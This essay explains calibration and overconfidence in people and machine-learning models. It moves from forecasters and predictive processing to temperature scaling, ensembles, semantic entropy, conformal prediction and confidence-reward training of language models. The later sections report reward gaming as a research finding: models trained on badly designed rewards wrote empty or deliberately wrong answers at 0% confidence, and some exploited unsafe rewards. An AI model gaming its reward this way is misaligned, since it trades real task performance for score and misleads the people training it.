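Prediction error could not correct this illusion, because someone who expects a zipper to close when they pull the tab is right nearly every time, whatever they believe about its teeth. Similarly, the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits accurately but predicted forces poorly. People in the explanation studies also overrated their understanding. The transformer lacked an understanding of gravity, but no one asked it to rate its understanding.

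In a later study, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five they had not explained, which complicates the usual account. Second ratings are sometimes lower even when nothing has happened in between, so two further experiments included a group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. In these experiments too, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, they reported knowing less about how snow forms.

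Failing to explain how one thing works may make people doubt their knowledge in general. If explaining a zipper only exposed gaps in what people know about zippers, it should not affect how well they think they understand snow. A fall in ratings therefore doesn't measure how much someone had overrated their grasp of a particular device. To measure that, researchers need to compare ratings with an independent test of what the person knows.

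### What weather forecasters learn from rain

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could do this reliably.

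*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers almost 13 million rain forecasts from three services at 734 American weather stations. Between October and March, the National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day gave rain an average chance of 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. Three days ahead, the average forecast was 16.8%, and it again rained 21.8% of the time. Some of this shortfall may be because the service's website left out chances of 0% and usually those of 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as zero.

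Comparing averages is only a first check, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Modern forecasts also depend heavily on computer models, so they are better evidence about forecasting services than about individual people. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that a published forecast is honest. Bickel and colleagues note that an earlier study found that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, artificially avoided forecasts of 50%.

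Rain forecasting makes errors of confidence easy to see. The forecaster commits to a number in advance and learns the outcome within a day or so, while the reasons for the forecast are still fresh. Rain is also easy to recognise, which leaves little room to reinterpret a failure as a success. And forecasters make enough forecasts to tell miscalibration from bad luck. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days would see rain on five or fewer of them about 15% of the time. Over 100 such days, the chance of 50 or fewer rainy days is less than 1 in 10,000, so luck would no longer be a believable explanation.

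The people diagnosing zombie diseases also got quick and clear feedback, yet they became overconfident. One possible reason is that they had seen too few cases. Another is that they were told only whether each diagnosis was right, so someone who was 95% sure and right got the same feedback as someone who was 60% sure and right. The rewards used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also ignore confidence, while the Brier score takes it into account. Sanchez and Dunning did not test whether scoring people's stated probabilities would have prevented their overconfidence, so this parallel is only a hypothesis.

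Other evidence suggests that feedback helps. *Individual differences in overconfidence* cites research in which timely, informative feedback improved both performance and calibration, including a forecasting study where the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. In an experiment in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, people guessed answers over 20 rounds and then found out whether they were right. Their average confidence fell from 60.2% in the first round to 52.8% in the last, while their accuracy across all rounds was 50.3%.

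But that average combined rounds involving coins with rounds involving weights. People were right 61% of the time on the coins and 39.8% on the weights, yet they were about equally confident in both. They were therefore underconfident on the easier questions and overconfident on the harder ones, a hard-easy effect that language models also show. Experience had brought their confidence closer to their overall accuracy, but they hadn't learned which questions they were bad at.

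Experience in a field also doesn't guarantee useful feedback. Hong and colleagues describe a study by Stuart Oskamp in which clinicians assessed one patient as they received more of the case history. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Clinicians can learn more about a patient without learning whether their last diagnosis was right. The Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* reports that Han and Dunning tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and found them less overconfident on average than other people, apparently because they got more answers right. That would bring their accuracy closer to their confidence without making them any better at noticing their mistakes.

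### How confidence changes what an error teaches

A simple account of learning from error needs no confidence at all. In the rule proposed by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, a learner shifts its estimate by a fixed fraction α of the prediction error:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

This rule stores only the estimate, so after the next head it moves a 50% estimate based on two tosses as far as one based on 10,000. A Bayesian who began by treating all biases as equally likely uses a different fraction, which depends on the number of tosses n already seen:

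α = 1/(n + 3)

Another head moves the Bayesian's forecast from 50% to 60% after two tosses, but by only 0.005 percentage points after 10,000. A learner needs a measure of how much it already knows to choose what fraction of each error to correct.

Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, found that people have a sense of how reliable their learned estimates are. Eighteen participants saw or heard long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. The probability of each stimulus depended on the one before it, and these probabilities occasionally changed without warning. After every 12 to 18 stimuli, participants estimated the probability of the next one and rated their confidence in the estimate. The researchers compared both answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer that had seen the same sequence.

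People's estimates closely followed the ideal observer's. Their confidence also rose and fell with the ideal observer's, growing as evidence accumulated during a stable period. It therefore carried information about epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary classifier's single probability leaves out. But participants rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all sure" to "completely sure", and no point on that scale is the correct one for a given amount of evidence. The experiment therefore shows that their confidence changed in the right direction, but not whether it was too high overall.

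The eLife study *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* examined how people use confidence after an error. It gives the example of a darts player who misses. If the dart left the hand as intended, the player's aim was wrong and the player should adjust it. If the player felt the dart slip, the miss was predictable and gives little information about the aim. The more certain the player was of where the dart would land, the more the player can learn when it lands somewhere else.

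In one study, 40 people learned to press a button after an unknown target interval. After each press, they predicted how early or late it was, rated their confidence in that prediction, and then saw the true error. Their predictions were more accurate when they were more confident. People whose confidence tracked accuracy more closely also improved faster, though they did not perform significantly better overall.

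The researchers call this tracking "confidence calibration", but in the terms used here it is closer to discrimination, because it measures whether confidence rises with accuracy, not whether the two are equal. Better tracking was correlated with faster learning across people, but something else, such as attention, could explain both. When the researchers varied only the tracking in a computer simulation, better tracking did produce faster learning.

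They also recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. One signal, which peaks about a quarter of a second after feedback, depended on whether the result was worse than the person had just predicted, but not significantly on the size of the error. A slightly later signal, linked to surprise, was stronger when the prediction was further off and when the person had been more confident.

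### The brain as a prediction machine

Predictive processing generalizes such findings into a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Higher levels of processing send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower levels send back the difference between prediction and input. The brain can reduce this error by changing its expectations or by acting to make them come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed the most ambitious version, in which the single principle of reducing prediction error explains perception, learning and action. The scalp recordings are compatible with the theory, but also with narrower ones in which prediction errors drive only some kinds of learning.

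The theory gives each error a weight that depends on its precision, meaning how reliable the brain expects the signal to be. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. In the simplest case,

new belief = expectation + w × (signal − expectation)

w = signal precision/(signal precision + expectation precision)

In fog, for example, the brain should give less weight to what the eyes report and more to what it expects.

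A brain that gets these weights wrong can become overconfident. Suppose a person expects a sound to come from straight ahead, and both their expectations and their hearing are typically off by 10 degrees. Giving the two equal weight is best, and reduces the typical error to 7.1 degrees. If the brain instead treats the expectation as nine times as precise as it really is, it moves only a tenth of the way towards what it hears. Its typical error is then 9.1 degrees, but it estimates the error at only 3.2 degrees.

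In the theory, the brain also has to learn these precisions, and what it minimises matters here as much as it does for a neural network. If it reduced only the weighted error, it could succeed by giving every error a precision of zero and ignoring them all. Friston's version prevents this with an extra term. For a prediction error ε and a precision π, the brain reduces the average of

½(πε² − ln π)

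This is lowest when 1/π, the expected squared error, equals the average squared error. Apart from a constant, the formula is the log loss of a bell-shaped forecast. A brain that minimised it fully would be calibrated about the typical size of its errors, for the same reason that a proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities. But neurons may not compute anything like this formula, and the beginner's bubble shows that people's confidence can be miscalibrated even when they learn of their errors promptly.

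### The dark room

People explore, play and seek out novelty. A well-known objection to the idea that the brain works to reduce prediction error is that people would then look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. People have evolved to expect food, warmth and company, so a person in a dark room would soon register large prediction errors as hunger grew. In later versions of the theory, a creature also reduces its errors in the long run by choosing actions that help it learn about the world, which accounts for curiosity.

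Critics respond that "expecting" to be fed then means much the same as wanting to be fed. If a theorist can explain any behaviour by supposing that the creature expected to behave that way, the theory is hard to test. The reply shows that the theory is compatible with exploration, but evidence for the theory has to come from specific predictions about when and how much people explore.

Most of the machine-learning models discussed so far can't retreat to a dark room, because developers choose their training data, but a system that gathers its own data could. It would make small errors and have well-calibrated confidence in the few situations it visited, but we couldn't tell from this how well it would do anywhere else. The students who stopped asking for symptoms after five minutes of study also limited their evidence, though less severely, and more likely because they were confident than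 because they wanted to avoid surprise.

### Hearing a sound that isn't there

If the brain gives too much weight to its expectations, it might perceive things that aren't there. Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested this in 2017. They repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a faint tone, so that people learned to expect the tone, and then sometimes showed the checkerboard alone. Participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were.

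Two of the four groups, each of about 15 people, regularly heard voices, and two did not. In each pair, one group had a psychotic illness and the other did not. Some people in every group reported tones that had not been played, but the groups that heard voices did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. Brain scans during these false reports showed activity in areas that also responded to real tones, which suggests that people were not just guessing.

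The explanation in terms of precision comes from a mathematical model that the researchers fitted to each person's responses. In this model, the people who heard voices gave more weight to learned expectations, relative to what reached their ears, than the others did. The people with psychosis were also slower to revise their beliefs about how likely the link between pattern and tone was to change.

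The experiment manipulated expectations, so it gives good evidence that learned expectations can produce false perceptions. It did not manipulate how much weight people gave those expectations, and a comparison between groups can't show that giving them more weight causes everyday hallucinations. In the hollow-mask illusion, the expectation of a normal face makes the inside of a mask appear to bulge outwards. People with schizophrenia are less likely than others to be fooled by it, which suggests that they give this expectation less weight, not more. Strong expectations may therefore account for only some symptoms or some levels of processing.

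Language models' hallucinations have little in common with these hallucinations except the name. The participants reported a tone despite sensory evidence of silence, whereas a base model that invents a birthday may have no evidence in its context to override. A closer match would be a model that repeated a fact from its training even though the document it was reading contradicted it.

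## Which methods estimate a trained model's uncertainty, and where do they fail?

Developers can correct a trained model's confidence by comparing it with the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. They can also estimate uncertainty by measuring disagreement between several models or between several answers from one model. These methods keep the usual training loss, unlike pair prediction or training a model to report its own uncertainty. They often work well on familiar cases but work poorly on errors that a model makes confidently every time.

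### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

probability of option k = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out of training. Guo and colleagues found that this takes a fraction of a second. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. For the model that was 90% confident in ten yes-or-no answers and got seven right, the best temperature is about 2.6, which lowers its confidence from 90% to 70%.

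Fitting the temperature T on the training examples would give the wrong value. Once a network classifies all of them correctly, lowering T always reduces its log loss on them, just as larger weights do. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) therefore warn against letting a network learn its temperature during training in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*.

The table shows the ECE that Guo and colleagues measured before and after the adjustment. The last column is for matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a grid of adjustable numbers.

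| Data and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | Failed to converge |
| 20 News, text classifier | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |
| Reuters, text classifier | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Temperature scaling cut calibration error by about half or more in every test except Reuters, where it was already small. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and left the network worse calibrated than before.

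Dividing the logits by a temperature T never changes the order of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same. On yes-or-no questions it also preserves the order of the questions from least to most confident, so AUROC stays the same too. With more options, the order of the questions can change. Suppose a model gives 55% to its top answer on a question with two options, and 60% to its top answer on a question with ten, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. At a temperature of 2, the 55% becomes about 53% and the 60% becomes about 29%, so the model is now more confident on the first question than on the second.

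A single temperature can't correct errors in opposite directions. In the logistic regression that Błasiok and colleagues analysed, a forecast of 79% should have been 50% and one of 83% should have been 100%, but any temperature that lowers one also lowers the other. Joy and colleagues point out that temperature scaling tends to lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, because networks are usually overconfident on average. They trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image, which lowered expected calibration error on ordinary and altered images.

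Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, set the temperature so that average confidence on held-out examples equals accuracy. The results were nearly the same as when choosing the temperature that minimizes log loss. Neither method helped much for one CIFAR-100 network, where expected calibration error fell from 5.3% to 4.6% with one and 4.4% with the other. They also cite a proof that adjustments of this kind cannot guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data.

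The temperature suits only data similar to the held-out examples used to choose it. A network that needs a temperature of 1.5 on clear photographs may need 3 on blurred ones, and the method cannot detect the blur. This fits temperature scaling's poor results on corrupted images in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

### Ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

To build an ensemble, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training about five separate networks with a proper scoring rule. Each starts from different random weights and sees the whole dataset in a different order. For a new input, the ensemble averages the probabilities from its M networks:

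p = (1/M) Σ pₘ

Training tends to make the networks in an ensemble give similar predictions on cases like those in the training data, but they can differ more on other cases. When networks that are each 95% confident choose different answers, their averaged prediction is less confident than any single network's.

The spread also helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If θ is one network's probability for a yes-or-no question and θ̄ is the average over the ensemble,

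θ̄(1 − θ̄) = average of θ(1 − θ) + Var(θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty in the averaged forecast. On the right, the average is the uncertainty within the individual forecasts, and the variance is the disagreement between them. If four networks all forecast 50%, the total is 0.25 and none of it comes from disagreement. If two forecast 95% and two forecast 5%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it comes from disagreement. Agreement on 50% suggests that the outcome itself is random, while a split between 95% and 5% suggests that the data don't determine the answer.

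Disagreement between networks can understate uncertainty, because the networks can all predict the same average and ignore the noise around it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Uncertainty estimates were better when each network in the ensemble also learned to predict the size of its own errors than when they came only from the spread between single-number predictions.

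Approximate Bayesian networks also average many forecasts, and how well they work depends on the approximation as well as the prior. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a trained network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averages the predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues regard this as closer to an ensemble with shared weights than to Bayesian inference, at least when the share of units switched off doesn't depend on the data. In their tests, ensembles did at least as well as approximate Bayesian networks.

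Ensembles have one advantage over Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false. The Bayesian who considered only 40% and 60% for a fair coin became nearly certain of one of them. An ensemble with one member at each value keeps weighting them equally, so its forecast stays at 50%.

But disagreement between networks can reveal only the uncertainty that the training data left unresolved. Five networks trained on Kina and Petersen's X-rays could all learn to rely on the chest drain, and they would then agree even when it was misleading. Giving each network a different random sample of the data wouldn't remove the link between drains and disease, which is present in every sample. Such sampling also made performance worse for Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, because a standard bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

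### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Training five copies of a large language model is expensive, but developers can compare models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

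Shared training data may not explain all of this. Models may also choose the same wrong option because it is more plausible than the other wrong ones. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both gave the correct answer would also appear to share an error, and this would happen more often with accurate models.

Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

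Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The experiment covered 15 open models and used their internal activity to determine whether each model accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

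If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

### Semantic entropy

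Developers can also ask one model the same question several times and see whether its answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and, like Nakkiran and colleagues, group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model decides. They then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and calculate the entropy of the groups:

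semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be the share of samples in each group, which works about as well.

For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of ten samples name G12C and four name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten name the same target in different words, it is zero. Treating those ten wordings as separate, equally likely answers would give 2.30 and make the model look very uncertain.

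Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. For longer texts, such as biographies, the team split the text into claims, generated questions answered by each claim, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. Grouping errors can make a correct answer look uncertain, as happened when the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998".

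Semantic entropy has a more serious limitation. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes its semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such errors. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how much this matters, counting an error as repeated if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions. The probe, which reads the model's internal activity, was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

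| Method | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with evidence from a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. When a model repeats the same error in every sample, all the answers fall into one group, so the entropy is as low as possible. A right answer can match that entropy but can't go below it, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5 if the method uses the same samples and grouping. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, presumably because some details of the calculation differed.

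The second model helped because the models' repeated errors seldom coincided. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap, but the two studies measured different things. These questions were open-ended, so there were many more possible wrong answers, and an error counted as shared only if both models repeated it in every sample. Llama3.1-70B is also larger, so it may have known some of the answers.

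### How the methods compare on newer chatbots

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's written output. It tested them on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. No method was best in every setting. The table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over the four models.

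| Method | Open-ended: AUROC | Open-ended: ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC | Multiple choice: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once for a confidence level | 0.72 | 23% | 0.76 | 17% |
| Ask once for several answers with probabilities | 0.77 | 14% | 0.79 | 9% |
| Ask five times for several answers with probabilities | 0.83 | 9% | 0.84 | 6% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 16% | 0.69 | 17% |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 16% | 0.77 | 10% |

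On open-ended questions, asking a model once for several answers with probabilities worked slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs repeated samples. The prompt includes a "none of the above" option and requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, so the model cannot give high confidence to several conflicting answers. Wang and Zhang used five samples for semantic entropy, while Farquhar and colleagues used ten, so the method might have done better with more samples. Its expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how researchers convert entropy into a probability.

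SteerConf had the highest AUROC on open-ended questions. It prompts a model with the same question under instructions to be anywhere from very cautious to very confident. It then combines the average stated confidence with measures of how stable the confidence and the answers are.

Results for individual models can differ greatly from the average. Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 64%. Asking it five times for several answers reduced this to 8%. But GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and its confidence when asked once had an ECE of only 1%. Asking five times for several answers raised this to 19%. Wang and Zhang suggest that in such cases a few inconsistent samples lower confidence too much. As with temperature scaling, a developer therefore needs to test the method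 on the intended model and task.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single confidence level, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the idea, which works with any trained model. It needs labelled examples held out of training and a score for how poorly the model predicted each one. A common choice is

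score = 1 − probability given to the right answer

Suppose a developer has 99 held-out scans and wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The developer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold. The set for a new scan contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A scan with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% gets a set of two diagnoses, while a scan with 97% on one diagnosis gets a set of one.

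The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that all possible orders of the 100 scans, old and new, are equally likely. Independent scans from the same source satisfy it. The score of the new scan's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, if there are no ties. It is within the threshold if it takes one of the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of exactly 90%. In general, with n held-out scores and a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position

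k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. A poor model has the same coverage but needs larger sets. But the 90% is an average over the possible choices of held-out scans. With one particular group of 99 scans, long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 scans by about 1 point.

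Exchangeability fails if the hospital replaces its scanner, or if doctors start consulting the model only about cases they find difficult. If 25% of the new scores are above the old threshold, coverage falls to 75%. The prediction sets may look the same, so the hospital would have to check them against new diagnoses to detect the drop.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. Suppose 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 96% of adults and only 36% of children, overall coverage is

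0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%

The developer can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for children, but only with enough labelled examples, which for 90% coverage means at least nine in each group. With eight, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only set certain to meet the guarantee contains every diagnosis. The developer also can't calculate a separate threshold for a group that nobody has identified.

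Confident errors are one such group. If a network gives 99% to a wrong diagnosis, the set will usually contain only that diagnosis. The guarantee allows this as long as these and any other misses make up no more than 10% of cases. If confident errors are more common than that, the sets have to grow. For example, if the right diagnosis had a probability of only 1% in 15 of the 99 held-out scans, the 90th smallest score would be at least 0.99. Every set would then include all diagnoses with a probability of 1% or more, and doctors would learn little from the sets.

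No amount of data from familiar cases can turn average coverage into a guarantee for every individual case. In Young's example of two locations, labels from the first give no information about the hidden coin flip at the second. A set that is certain to contain the right label at the second location must therefore contain both possible labels.

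## Can models be trained to report their uncertainty?

Developers can train a model to report its uncertainty by making its reward depend on how well its stated confidence matches its results. In experiments with small open models, this removed most of the calibration error on familiar kinds of question but usually lowered accuracy slightly. Considerable error remained on unfamiliar subjects, and it is less clear whether the approach works for long tasks.

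### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual RLVR reward, which ignores confidence, and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = a − (q − a)²

With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

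p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest by reporting the true probability, which gives an average score of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also scores highest by giving its most likely answer. In the earlier example, where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, answering A with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and answering B with 40% confidence scores 0.16. Answering A with 100% confidence scores only 0.20.

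The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer of A would earn −0.24 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, the maximum. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why a log score can reward wrong answers

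If the reward uses log loss instead, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The best report for any given answer is still q = p, but the expected reward for an honest report no longer always rises with p.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
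| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, if the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, it gets more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A larger bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but not remove it, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a simple game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier score predicted correctly 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02, while the one trained with the log score gave the invalid answer nearly every time. The log score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs.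 Accuracy there was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a more exact condition. A reward that makes honest reports best also favours the most likely answer if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence approaches zero. Such a reward can still penalise confident errors without limit. One of their safe rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A Brier penalty with twice the weight of the correctness reward is unsafe, because an honest answer with probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. They report that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions in practical datasets. They also prove that, apart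 from fixed bonuses, every safe reward is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalties averaged over many confidence targets.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. The researchers used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence.

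The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other tests covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier is a second model that was trained to judge the RLVR model's answers and is just as large.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
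| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate in both settings, so it was close to certain of every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests it more than halved the calibration error, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is still large. On those tests, the RLCR model often gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

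Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE was only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

Training on mathematics gave a similar but weaker result. RLCR cut the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 73%, but a separate classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On other subjects, ECE was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.49 for RLVR, but RLCR's accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The gains also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

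### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

The derivation shows that the best possible model under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, but training may not reach it. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy under RLCR peaked at around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving.

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict whenever a model is overconfident. Models tend to be more confident in right responses than in wrong ones, so training that makes right responses more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But their calculation holds fixed the accuracy that confidence should match. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. At 60% accuracy, its average confidence is 91%, which is 31 points too high. If accuracy rises to 70%, average confidence rises to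 92%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points.

A more convincing reason for a conflict is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. If a model solves a problem correctly but states 10% confidence, it earns 0.19. In a group where the other solutions were also right and earned 0.99, GRPO would make this solution less likely, although only its stated confidence was wrong.

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), avoids this by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence for being close to a target. That target combines whether this response was right with the share of responses in its group that were right, which is a steadier signal than a single outcome.

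The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated number and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a large group of responses are right, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 85% for a right response and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its responses are right gets the highest average reward by stating 85%, the more common target, even though only 70% of its responses are right.

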